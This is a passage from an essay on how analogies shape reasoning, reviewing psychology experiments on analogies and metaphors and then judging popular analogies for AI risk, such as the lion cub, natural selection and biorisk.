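The psychologists expected people who pictured electricity as flowing water to do better on problems about batteries, and people who pictured it as a moving crowd to do better on problems about resistors. They gave the problems to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics, then asked how they had pictured electricity. Only 15 had kept to one picture throughout and met the other conditions for inclusion. Seven had pictured a flowing fluid and eight had pictured moving objects, and their mistakes followed the expected pattern.

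The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because 15 people is a very small sample. The psychologists reported that chance alone would produce such a pattern less than 5% of the time, but their published statistic, F(1,13) = 4.53, corresponds to about 5.3%.

One student who was thinking of water predicted that two resistors in parallel would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the student imagined an arena with two gates, saw that twice as many people could get through and gave the right answer. The water analogy could also have led to that answer, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one, but the student had not thought about water in that way.

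In a second experiment, the psychologists taught each of 18 people one of three analogies for an electric circuit. Seven learned to picture the current as mice running along a corridor while a loudspeaker shouted encouragement, six as water driven by a pump and five as water flowing from a reservoir. When asked about resistors in parallel, the mouse group said in 93% of their answers that the current would be at least as large as with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups.

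But the reservoir group did no better with batteries than the others, although the reservoir analogy should have made those problems easy. The psychologists then tested the group's knowledge of water and found that it was too poor for the analogy to help. The group got 35% of the questions about the rate of flow right, about what they would have got by guessing among "more", "less" and "the same".

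This is a problem for anyone who explains AI through natural selection or nuclear reactors, since many readers have mistaken ideas about both. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares explain perfectly how evolution corresponds to AI, a reader who thinks that evolution steadily improves every species will take a different lesson from the comparison than they intended.

### Medical students and household plumbing

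*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues, 1988) describes eight ways in which analogies had misled medical students. In one of them, called "missing properties", the analogy omits a deciding feature, which then never becomes part of the student's understanding.

One example is the comparison of blood circulation to household plumbing. Water in a house is under steady pressure, but the heart pumps in beats and has to accelerate the blood each time. Students who relied on the plumbing analogy tended to leave out this acceleration when they explained blood pressure.

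Students could also know about a difference and still not use it. They all knew that blood vessels stretch and household pipes don't. A vessel's stretchiness affects blood flow separately from its resistance, which depends on its width. But students often ignored this effect or explained it as a change in width, because resistance is the only thing that matters much in rigid pipes. Most had taken a course that covered the full explanation.

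A reader can know that developers train an AI in a way that nobody trains a wild lion cub, yet still reason about the AI as if training made no difference. This weakens a common defense of AI analogies, that everyone knows an AI isn't really a lion cub.

Spiro and colleagues doubted that warnings were enough. They wrote that students tended to retain only the analogy, even when teachers and textbooks stressed its limits. Gray and Holyoak (2021) are more optimistic. They discuss a classroom analogy between a cell and a restaurant kitchen. Kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two and have nothing like the complex control of genes in the nucleus, but Gray and Holyoak think the analogy can still be valuable if the instructor recognizes these shortcomings.

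The two views are partly compatible. Spiro and colleagues accepted simple analogies for beginners but worried about what happens later, when a future doctor needs to get the details right. Shute (1996) also suggested that their warnings might apply more to complex knowledge than to simple concepts. Readers of a popular book on AI are beginners, but they have to judge a claim that experts dispute, which takes more than a beginner's understanding.

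As a remedy, Spiro and colleagues proposed using several analogies, each chosen to correct the last. Their main example is a muscle fiber, which contracts when tiny arms inside it pull on neighboring strands. Students often learn to picture a rowing crew. The oars look like the arms, but the arms don't all pull in one direction or in unison, as a crew does. So the teacher changes the picture to two groups rowing toward the middle. A turnbuckle, a threaded device that draws two rods together, then shows that the arms pull on something solid and that the fiber can shorten only so far. A woven finger trap shows that the fiber can also stretch only so far. Finally, the teacher adds someone calling out which rowers should pull, because a muscle doesn't use all its arms at once. Students learn to superimpose these pictures and use only the parts that fit the question.

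Spiro and colleagues had not finished any formal test of teaching with several analogies, though people sometimes cite their work as proof that several are better than one. They had used the method informally and thought it worked well. Their evidence of harm came from mistakes students made in open-ended interviews, in studies that were mostly about other things. They had no comparison group that learned the same material without analogies, so the students might have found blood pressure just as confusing without the plumbing analogy.

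They also noticed that students invented misleading analogies. Many compared a failing heart to an overstretched, saggy balloon and concluded that it fails because it has stretched too far. In fact, the heart fails because its muscle is not being activated properly, and it enlarges as a result. This is a problem for Barnett's proposal to rely much less on analogies, because readers who are given none may choose their own, and nobody can correct those the readers never mention.

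### A Geiger counter for gradient descent

Koppelaar (2025) tried out analogies for gradient descent in his bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Teaching Gradient Descent Through Analogies, Step by Step*. The learner imagines walking through a radioactive zone with a Geiger counter, where the radiation stands for the network's error. The learner measures the radiation, walks some distance in the direction where it falls, then stops and measures again.

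Fifteen people who had at least passed a course in machine learning rated six such analogies, with three to seven ratings for each. Most of the agreement scores were below zero, which means the raters agreed less than they would have by chance. Koppelaar then tested the two most promising analogies on 15 first-year computer science students. Eight read only definitions, and seven read the same definitions with the analogies. Each student answered one multiple-choice question before and one after each topic.

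| Topic | Right afterwards, definition only | Right afterwards, with analogy |
|---|---|---|
| What the error measure is for | 5 of 8 | 6 of 7 |
| Why training moves the way it does | 6 of 8 | 4 of 7 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Two students in the group without analogies answered the first question on gradient descent correctly but chose "I don't know" after reading the definition. The thesis's table of average gains mistakenly lists 0.75 and 0.571 for gradient descent, which are the shares of students who were right afterwards. The individual answers in the appendix give gains of 0.375 without the analogy and 0.143 with it.

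The experiment was too small to show much either way. With groups of seven and eight, a test reliably detects only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more, which is far larger than a paragraph about a Geiger counter would be likely to produce. Koppelaar concluded that it was unclear whether the analogies helped and called for larger studies.

The questions also covered only what the analogy includes. The walk with the Geiger counter, like Sabien's drawing, leaves out inductive bias, so a student could answer every question correctly without knowing that training has one.

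### Reminders of past wars

Policy advice often has no agreed right answer, so researchers can't count mistakes as they can with questions about circuits. Instead, they can give people the same facts with different comparisons and see whether their advice changes.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbor. Some versions contained details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others contained details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students reminded of the Second World War recommended stronger intervention than those reminded of Vietnam.

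Nobody in this experiment argued that the crisis was like either war. A reader can reply to an explicit comparison, as Barnett did to Cotra's lion cub, more easily than to one suggested by a detail such as a boxcar.

### Beasts and viruses

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighborhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighborhood. Both versions contained the same statistics.

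When asked what Addison should do, students who had read about crime described as a beast were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals and passing harsher laws. Those who had read about crime described as a virus were more likely to propose looking for root causes, reducing poverty and improving education. Another group of 28 people had earlier been asked what they would do about a real beast or virus in a city. They wanted to hunt the beast and kill or cage it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it from spreading. The students seem to have applied the same approaches to crime.

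Four online experiments followed, with between 185 and 347 participants each. In the first, a single word changed people's proposals. Everyone read that crime was ravaging Addison, and the versions differed only in calling it "a beast" or "a virus". In the second, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report with no metaphor. Their proposals did not differ by word, which suggests that the word has an effect only when it describes crime.

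In the last two experiments, people chose one of four subjects to investigate, such as the schools or the police force, before giving advice. They tended to choose a subject that matched the metaphor when it was in the first sentence, but the metaphor made no difference when it was in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the information that comes after it.

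If that is right, it matters that popular writing on AI often begins with a story and then gives the argument. But the conclusion relies on a null result from 190 people, and a small effect could easily go undetected in a group that size.

People also seemed unaware of the metaphor's influence. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which part of the report had influenced them most, participants cited the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone, instead of the metaphor. Yet the metaphor could affect their answers about how to reduce crime more than whether they were Democrats or Republicans.

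Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that the effect also appeared when people chose solutions from a list instead of proposing their own. Again, very few thought the metaphor had played an important part in their decision, and few could remember which word they had read.

### "Crime is a problem"

These experiments compared describing crime as a beast with describing it as a virus, but never included a plain description, so they couldn't show whether the beast had made people harsher or the virus had made them milder. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also wrote a second version of the report without its many other metaphors that suited both a beast and a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems".

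They ran four experiments. The first was in Dutch and moved the crime wave to the real city of Almere, because Dutch readers would have known that their country had no large, crime-ridden city called Addison. The other three were in the United States. In the first two experiments, people chose their preferred policies both before and after they read the report, which showed whether anyone had changed their mind.

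Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. Reading about crime made people more favorable to enforcement whether the text called it a beast, a virus or a problem. The earlier studies could not have detected this shift because they did not ask people for their preferences before the reading.

A replication can miss a real effect because it has too few participants, and Steen and colleagues checked for this. Their first three experiments, with roughly 250 people each, had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. By the usual convention, an effect is small if, for example, 55% of one group and 45% of the other choose enforcement. They calculated that they would need at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so they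 made the fourth experiment large enough and again detected no effect.

The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied with three preliminary surveys and two new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They argued that such experiments need carefully prepared materials and up-to-date information about what people already think.

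The 2013 study counted three of its five policy options as enforcement: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, and neighborhood watch programs with more community outreach. Someone who thinks of crime as a virus might well choose the third option because outreach could stop crime from spreading, and the researchers would have recorded that as a vote for enforcement.

The reply is reasonable, but if a change in public opinion or in the classification of one option can hide the effect, the effect is fragile. The studies suggest that one metaphorical word in a short text sometimes shifts opinion, usually not by much, and that nobody can yet predict when it will. They don't support the idea that whoever picks the metaphor controls what the public thinks.

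It is hard to say whether analogies for AI have stronger effects. A book can return to one comparison throughout a chapter, which gives readers far more exposure than a single word does. But in Steen and colleagues' experiments, the extra metaphors in the crime report made no difference. Most people also have opinions about crime already. People with no settled view of AI may be easier to influence, or they may forget the comparison as soon as they hear another.

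### What the researchers did not ask

The better-controlled studies measured only immediate effects. The online crime experiments of 2011, for example, took five or six minutes, and people answered right after reading the report, so the results can't show whether a metaphor still affects anyone a week later. The evidence of lasting effects comes from Spiro and colleagues, whose study had the weakest controls. They described misconceptions that lasted through much of a medical education, but they didn't measure how long any one of them lasted.

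Most of these researchers measured what people inferred, recommended or remembered. None directly tested whether readers notice that an analogy leaves out a decisive feature, or how they respond when a critic points it out. The closest evidence comes from the medical students, who learned about stretchy vessels and pulsing pressure but still reasoned as if blood flowed through household pipes. This makes it plausible that someone who thinks of AI training in terms of Sabien's drawing will treat inductive bias as a quibble, but doesn't prove it.

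An experiment could test whether Sabien's drawing makes an objection harder to understand or makes readers harder to persuade. One group would see the drawing, and another would read a plain statement that passing tests doesn't show how a system will behave elsewhere. Both groups would estimate how likely training is to go wrong. They would then read the objection that training favors simple functions, say whether and why it matters to the question, and estimate again. If the group that saw the drawing was more likely to call the objection irrelevant, the drawing would have made it harder to understand. If that group understood the objection just as well but changed its estimates less, the drawing would have made its members harder to persuade. Asking the same people again a month later would show how long either effect lasted.

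To have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, the experiment would need about 400 people in each, more than 50 times as many as read the Geiger counter analogy in Delft.

### Fifty-five analogies and the law

Courts and governments also use analogies, and their choices can last longer than a reader's first impression. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas, lists 55 ways of describing AI and what each one emphasizes to policymakers. Some describe what AI is, such as a brain, an alien or a trick. Others describe how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Calling AI a "black box", for example, draws policymakers' attention to how hard it is to explain, but may lead them to overlook the human decisions behind it. Some of the descriptions, such as software and a field of science,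 are literally true, so they aren't analogies in the ordinary sense.

The review also describes cases where an analogy seems to have affected policy. For more than a decade, the US military treated the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. This gave the military a larger role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, US courts hearing censorship cases about search engines tended to compare search results with newspaper editorials.

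Similar arguments have begun over AI. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the pictures they learned from. Critics said that the models don't store such copies and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. The collage analogy suggests that the companies are infringing copyright, while the inspector analogy suggests that they aren't.

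In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might have some of this protection if the chatbot is like a search engine, but could be liable for false or unlawful statements if the chatbot creates content of its own.

Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals used in war. These comparisons have very different implications for whether the weapons are legal.

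An analogy can have more direct effects in law than in the crime experiments. A judge who accepts that a chatbot is like a search engine can apply the rule for search engines, and later courts may follow, so the analogy affects people who have never heard it. But none of these cases has a comparison group. The United States might have created Cyber Command even if nobody had used the word "cyberspace", and judges may sometimes choose the comparison that leads to a result they already favor.

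The review discusses two analogies used in the debate over whether researchers should publish AI systems that others could misuse. One compares AI with open science, in which researchers should share what they find. The other compares it with computer security, in which publishing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders more than attackers because defenders can then fix it. Both analogies favor openness, at least in many cases, but they leave out the deciding feature, which is whether anyone can repair the weakness that an AI system exploits. A company can patch a program soon after someone reports a flaw, but there may be no practical way to stop people from believing a convincing fake.

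## How to judge an analogy used to persuade and one used to evaluate

Six comparisons from the debate each leave out a feature that decides whether the conclusion holds. For each, the table gives the strongest conclusion people tend to draw and the smallest change to the source case that would let a listener raise the missing objection.

| Source case | Conclusion | Feature left out | Objection a listener can't state | Smallest change |
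|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes that fit the test lines | Training will probably produce an AI the developers didn't want | Inductive bias | "Training favors some of the shapes that fit" | Make some shapes likelier to turn up than others |
| Natural selection | An AI will almost certainly have motives its developers didn't intend | Someone who chooses the objective | "Developers can add cases that separate the goal from its substitutes" | Replace nature with a breeder |
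| Space probe | Developers get only one try | Power that grows in small steps | "Slightly weaker systems will reveal most of the faults" | Launch a series of probes, each going a little farther |
| Bernard Arnault's $77 | A superintelligence won't spare the Earth | How much the AI cares about people | "It might care a little, and that could be enough" | Have someone he is slightly fond of ask him |
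| Lion cub | A friendly AI will probably turn on us once it is strong | Selection for good behavior | "Trainers select for friendliness" | Take the cub from a line bred for tameness |
| Risky surgery | Humanity should accept a large risk to get superintelligence | People who never agreed, and people not yet born | "You are operating on everyone" | Let the operation endanger the whole town |

Every change in the last column fits into a sentence, so lack of space can't explain the omissions. The changes don't refute the original analogies, since a cub from a tame line might still maul someone and a series of probes might still fail on the longest flight. But they give a listener a reason to ask how tame the line is, or how much one can learn from the short flights, and then to ask the same about AI.

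Some speakers were more open than others about what they left out. Bostrom said in his abstract that he was counting only people now alive, and Cotra warned her listeners that all such analogies are imperfect. Yudkowsky called the Arnault comparison narrow, but only in a follow-up. On their book's website, he and Soares discuss several differences between evolution and training, but many of the book's readers will never look there.

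The strength of the conclusion matters too. The drawing, natural selection and the lion cub all support their conclusions if "probably" and "almost certainly" are weakened to "might". The Arnault comparison supports only a conditional claim. The surgery comparison is used to recommend a decision, which depends on values as well as facts. Anyone judging an analogy should therefore start by writing out its conclusion, including any "might", "probably" or "should".

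### Six questions for evaluating a claim

These questions are for someone who wants to find out whether a claim about AI is true.

1. What produces the conclusion in the source case, and does the same thing operate in the target case?
2. Does every deciding feature of the target case have a counterpart in the source case?
3. Can a critic put the strongest objection in the analogy's own terms?
4. Has the arguer tried the best rival analogy?
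5. Does the comparison lead to a prediction that could fail?
6. Does the argument survive when someone restates it without the analogy?

In *Argumentation Schemes for Argument from Analogy* (2014), the philosopher Douglas Walton lists three critical questions to ask about an analogy. Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison? Is the conclusion right in the source case? Is there another similar case that leads to a different conclusion? People often skip the second question, but critics of the evolution analogy asked it when they doubted that humans have strayed so far from what natural selection favored.

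Walton asks for another case that resembles the source case, but in his diagram that case resembles the target case. The diagram's version is better, because a golden retriever is informative about AI only if it is like an AI, whether or not it is like a lion.

Walton's main example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous argument about abortion. In it, music lovers kidnap you and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who needs the use of your kidneys for nine months to survive. Thomson expected readers to agree that you may disconnect yourself, and argued that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy. Walton points out that the kidnapped person did nothing to cause the connection. The analogy therefore applies only to pregnancies that the woman had no choice about, such as those resulting from rape, so it gives much weaker support to a general right to abortion.

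Questions like these can reveal an analogy's weak points, but they don't settle how strongly an analogy that passes them supports its conclusion. Walton (2012), in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*, says a good analogy shifts a weight of evidence, which later evidence can shift back. In his 2014 version, whether a conclusion plausibly follows from the source case depends on the audience. That suits persuasion better than evaluation, because an audience can agree on something false. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that many of Walton's schemes are fallacious if the aim is true belief.

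Walton judges an analogy by its audience, but Norton judges it by whether a fact justifies it. *The Material Theory of Induction* calls this the analogy's *warranting fact*. Galileo saw dark shapes on the moon that looked and moved like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and he concluded that the moon has mountains. He was right, and the analogy was justified because light travels in straight lines on the moon too and tall things block it. The moon also has dry depressions that look much like seas. The analogy with seas has no warranting fact, because nothing about a depression guarantees that it holds water.

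Norton quotes the nineteenth-century logician Stanley Jevons, who said that we should never be satisfied with mere analogy and should look for the general laws that govern the case. This is hard to do with AI, where people disagree about those laws, but the advice still helps us see where to look. A fact about which motives gradient descent favors would warrant the argument from natural selection, and nobody will find that fact by learning more about our ancestors.

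### Turning the knobs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term *intuition pump* for a short story that makes a conclusion feel obvious. An online essay, *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, collects his advice on checking them. Dennett credits Douglas Hofstadter with the advice to "turn all the knobs", which means varying the story's details to see whether the conclusion still feels obvious.

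Hofstadter and Dennett tried this on John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and he concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five knobs, including the size of the system and the speed of the man inside it. Searle had written of "bits of paper", which encouraged readers to picture a program many orders of magnitude too small. When Hofstadter misquoted this as "a few slips", Searle complained that the change misrepresented his whole argument. Dennett answered that readers ought to know if such a tiny change could determine whether the thought experiment worked.

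At least two details of the Arnault comparison can be varied. If the request drops from $77 to one cent, Arnault might still ignore it, so the amount hardly matters. But if his daughter asks, he pays at once. The expectation that he will refuse therefore comes almost entirely from his not caring about the person who asks.

Dennett also thought that a thought experiment becomes less useful the farther it departs from reality. This standard seems too strict for a modest claim, such as the one the dragon story supports.

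A more serious problem is that changing a story's details can't reveal a factor the story leaves out. Redrawing Sabien's lines, for example, can't reveal inductive bias. The second question on the list therefore starts from the target case, and the evaluator has to list what the conclusion about AI depends on before looking at the story.

### Explaining a chip without an abacus

The last question on the list comes from Yudkowsky's own early writing. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) advised readers to ask how a thing works inside rather than what it resembles. A computer chip adds because its makers understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would carry it out, not because it resembles an abacus. They could explain this to someone who had never heard of an abacus.

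An analogy is only an illustration if the argument about AI still holds when restated without it. Otherwise, the argument depended on something in the analogy that nobody had stated. The restated argument doesn't need a full mechanism if similar comparisons have a good record, but with neither a mechanism nor a record it rests only on a resemblance. Doctors, for example, sometimes expect a drug that works in rats to work in people without knowing why it works, and they can defend this by citing how often rats have been a good guide before.

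Yudkowsky's main example was neural networks. He wrote that building a network because brains are networks, and expecting it to think, was "science by voodoo doll". A later commenter said this had "aged poorly", and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the resemblance alone achieved nothing, and that the networks also needed good training methods and enormous amounts of data and computing power. But he had also made it sound as if nothing would come of the idea. If an analogy does badly on all six questions, it gives no support to the claim, but the claim may still be true.

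### Four questions for persuading an audience

A speaker who already knows the answer uses an analogy to persuade others of it, not to find it. Dennett said in *Intuition Pumps* that the great and influential work in philosophy was "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid". Students remember Plato's cave years after they have forgotten the arguments around it. This memorability is a good reason to use an analogy but also to be careful with it, since any error in the analogy may last as long as the image.

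1. Does the speaker have grounds for the conclusion that don't depend on the analogy?
2. Would those grounds still support the conclusion, as the audience understood it, once the speaker disclosed what the analogy leaves out?
3. Will people who rely on the analogy choose sensible actions?
4. Does the speaker state the limits where the audience will see them?

Many people think it is fine to simplify for the public. In the discussion of Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), a commenter called Steve argued that nobody can explain anything without analogies. Even someone who hears that AI runs on computer chips will think of other things that run on chips, and the comparison will help in some ways and mislead in others. Public attention is also short, so if careful people refuse to simplify, the audience will hear only from those who dismiss the risk by saying that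 pocket calculators never took over the world.

All of that is true, but some omissions are still harmful. A physics teacher can leave out the quantum mechanics of metals without changing a beginner's answer to any question about a simple circuit, but a writer who leaves out inductive bias changes the reader's answer to "How likely is this?" Readers can use the second question on the list to tell the two cases apart, and the answer doesn't depend on how confident the speaker is.

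As Davis objected, a bad argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. It also leaves people unable to tell which news should change their minds. If researchers found a reliable way to check an AI's goals, someone whose fear of AI is based on the lion cub analogy wouldn't know whether the discovery mattered, because a cub grows into a lion whatever people learn about it.

An analogy that supports a true conclusion can also lead to the wrong action. Suppose you warn a neighbor that an approaching wildfire is like a flood, because it moves fast and nobody can hold it back. Both points are true, and the neighbor is right to leave. But people escape floods by going uphill, and fire usually spreads faster uphill. A plain warning to leave would have been safer because it would not have suggested that route.

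Stating an analogy's limits helps, but it may not be enough. Medical students who knew that blood vessels stretch still reasoned as if the vessels were rigid pipes. Changing the analogy to include the missing feature probably works better than adding a warning afterwards. A listener who imagines a cub from a tame line, for example, doesn't have to remember a separate caveat.

### Three proposed rules

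Some participants in the debate suggest treating analogies as weak evidence, and giving more weight to a model of how AI works or a record of how often similar things have happened. This is a good default. Anyone who followed it would not have treated Arnault's refusal as a forecast. But a model is only as good as its inputs, and a calculation with invented numbers can look more rigorous than it is. Yudkowsky's example also counts against a strict version of the rule. In 2008, the crude comparison with the brain was a better guide to which machines would succeed than his demand for a design whose workings someone could explain. A model should automatically outrank an analogy only if it has passed tests.

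Records of past cases have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide which cases count as similar. If two people can keep countering each other with new groups of cases, as they can with wild animals and pets, they are exchanging analogies. The choice of group is most trustworthy when both sides would have accepted it before they knew the result. Yudkowsky similarly thought, in his essay, that arguing from resemblance fails most reliably when someone is free to choose the comparison and has even a slight motive for picking one.

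Another proposal is to offer analogies in pairs and explain which one fits better. The second analogy shows the audience that the speaker chose between alternatives. But both analogies can leave out the same feature. Natural selection and dog breeding, for example, differ in whether anyone chooses the objective, and neither has anything like training on text that people wrote. People may also assume that the truth lies halfway between the two analogies. The method works best when the speaker picks the second analogy because it includes a feature the first leaves out, not because it conveys the opposite mood.

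The third proposal, to name the purpose of the comparison, seems the most useful. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson (2008), an economist who was debating Yudkowsky about the future of AI, explained why by listing what matters about a hammer for different purposes: the weight of its head for driving nails, its volume and mass for carrying it in a tool kit, and its texture and color for hanging it on a wall. A hammer and a mask with similar texture and color are alike to someone decorating a wall, but not to someone packing tools. Whether a similarity is deep or superficial therefore depends on the purpose, and a speaker who says only that AI is like X hasn't yet made a claim that anyone could check.

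A speaker can state an analogy's purpose in one sentence, such as "I mention the lion cub only to show that early friendliness isn't proof." This commits the speaker to that purpose, so the audience can object if the speaker later uses the same analogy as a forecast.

### When someone says "AI is different"

When someone cites a reassuring precedent, people who warn about AI often reply that AI is different. Electricity didn't make human workers unnecessary, and aircraft became safe, but neither could do a person's thinking or plan against its makers. This reply may well be right. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so people can imagine one that differs from any precedent in whatever way suits their argument. If they give this reply to every precedent, no fact about the past can count against their forecast.

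People who object to an analogy should apply the same objection to their own comparisons. Anyone who says that AI is different should name the difference, show how it affects the conclusion, and check whether their preferred comparison differs from AI in the same way. Someone who rejects the record of aviation because no aircraft ever resisted its designers can't use the Mars Climate Orbiter for the same purpose, because it didn't resist its designers either. They can still use it to show that ground tests miss faults, since that claim doesn't depend on resistance.

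Yudkowsky's essay sets a demanding standard for his later work. It says that arguments from resemblance start to fail when the two things have different underlying causes. He was rejecting the kind of comparison Hanson favored, between AI and earlier turning points such as farming and industry. But natural selection and gradient descent, which he and Soares compare, are also quite different processes. If they answer that the two share a mechanism, because both reward behavior without fixing motives, Hanson could equally claim a shared mechanism for his own comparison, since he was drawing on studies of innovation and economic growth.

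The test also applies to analogies used to reassure. Barnett and colleagues dismissed dragons as imaginary, but in the same essay they relied on genetically enhanced people, who are imaginary too. If one imaginary case can show that gradual change gives people time to notice problems, another imaginary case can show that it might not.

### AI risk as biological risk

People also compare AI risk with biological risk, which covers natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and biological weapons. In May 2024, the policy researcher David Manheim found the differences much more compelling than the similarities, and he listed the differences under three headings.

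| | Pathogens | AI, as of May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What can be attacked | Bodies, which change little and have evolved defenses | Bodies, computers, infrastructure, markets, courts and governments |
| Ways to limit the harm | Health systems, decades of work on laboratory safety, an international ban on biological weapons | Mostly theoretical, with at most a few thousand people working on them |
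| Rules and standards | Mandatory reporting of diseases, to bodies that everyone knows | No agreement on what to report, and nobody to report it to |

Manheim compared tens of trillions of dollars a year in health spending with a few tens of millions for managing AI risks. The first figure is too high, because the World Health Organization counted about $10 trillion in 2022, and most of that was for ordinary illness. The gap is still very large. The last row of the table is also out of date. Manheim called the effect of the EU's AI Act unclear, but the Act now requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

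One reader challenged the column on pathogens by pointing out that they can also attack crops and ecosystems. Manheim answered that those hosts, much like human bodies, are static and well adapted. Another reader doubted that anyone would call immunology well understood, since an immunologist asked whether a new vaccine would trigger an autoimmune reaction would say to run laboratory tests and then trials. Manheim agreed about the uncertainty and mentioned a predictive model that was right about 70% of the time. But he said that biologists at least have accepted methods for finding out, while nobody can verify that an AI is safe without deploying it. The exchange improved his list by showing that whether people can test something before release matters more than how well they understand it.

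In the discussion, Manheim named comparisons he would accept and others he strongly opposed. The table applies the six questions to one he accepted, the claim about governments, and one he opposed, the claim about regulation.

| Question | "We should regulate AI the way we regulate pathogens" | "Governments will pursue AI as they pursued biological weapons, without appreciating the danger" |
|---|---|---|
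| Same mechanism? | Only partly: a careless lab worker may fall ill, but a careless developer doesn't | Yes: it looks powerful, and a rival may get it first |
| Every deciding feature present? | No: AI can do harm in many more ways | No: AI also makes money |
| Strongest objection statable? | No: "What do you seal off, if the harm comes through markets?" | Yes: "Most governments gave those weapons up" |
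| Best rival? | Computer security | Human cloning, which governments have mostly left alone |
| Prediction that could fail? | Mandatory reporting will make repeated accidents rarer | Governments will carry on after a serious accident |
| Survives restatement? | For reporting, yes; for sealed laboratories, no | Yes, as a claim about rivalry |

Some history supports the claim about governments. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the program continued.

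This claim also shows that a difference between the two cases can strengthen a conclusion. Governments pursued biological weapons even though nobody made money from them. People do make money from AI, so governments have even more reason to pursue it. But the same difference weakens the related argument that countries could agree to ban dangerous AI because they agreed to ban biological weapons, since something profitable is harder to give up.

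The claim about regulation combines several claims. Manheim noted that biologists tend to accept safety rules because the rules protect them personally, and that AI developers have no such incentive. Developers will therefore not follow rules as willingly. The case for reporting accidents depends less on the comparison, because others can learn from a report whoever caused the accident. The lack of rules for AI refutes the claim that AI is already controlled in the way pathogens are, but not the claim that it should be.

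Comparing AI risk with computer security suggests a different policy from comparing it with biorisk. In a separate discussion of *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Manheim agreed that many of the differences he listed between biorisk and AI risk don't apply to computer security, and that the theft of an AI model is partly a security problem anyway. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens keep outsiders away, while software companies often pay outsiders to look for flaws. The two comparisons therefore support opposite answers on whether to give independent researchers access to a powerful model. Whoever decides has to ask whether a flaw the researchers find can be repaired before anyone exploits it.

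The biological comparison is stronger as persuasion. One commenter said that a single sentence of this sort was the fastest way to explain AI risk to a complete beginner, and that its first four words conveyed perhaps 30% of the case. Speakers who use the comparison usually have other reasons for concern. Disclosing the differences between AI and pathogens also does little harm to their case, because the ones Manheim describes mostly make AI look harder to manage.

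The comparison does worse on the choice of action. People who think of a pandemic may expect an outbreak they can see and trace, followed by a vaccine, and may decide to wait for the outbreak. Manheim thought people speaking to the public should stop using such shortcuts, but he accepted a sentence that named one specific similarity, such as that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against something that grows exponentially. That is better, but the speaker should still say what is growing in AI and why it keeps doubling. In a pandemic, infections multiply because each patient infects others, and if cases double every three days, waiting a week makes the outbreak five times as large.

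Steve objected to Manheim's title and thesis. He asked whether the similarities between himself and Manheim were more compelling than the differences, and said the question had no answer. They are nearly identical in a conversation about the heart and blood vessels, but probably not in one about movies. He argued that a difference can undermine a particular point but can't be compelling in general. Manheim replied that ideal reasoners would keep such points separate, but the people he heard didn't. He said they talked as if anyone who disliked Steve would dislike Manheim too.

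Steve is right about the logic, and Manheim's complaint about how people talk is believable. But Manheim's title has the fault he was complaining about, because it calls the whole comparison unhelpful without naming a use. Someone could quote it against the claim about governments, though he accepts that claim. His essay did say that the comparison can still be useful and that the differences are no reason to reject similar policies outright. When Steve pressed him, he suggested changing "Unhelpful" to "Often an Unhelpful", and Steve agreed that this was better.
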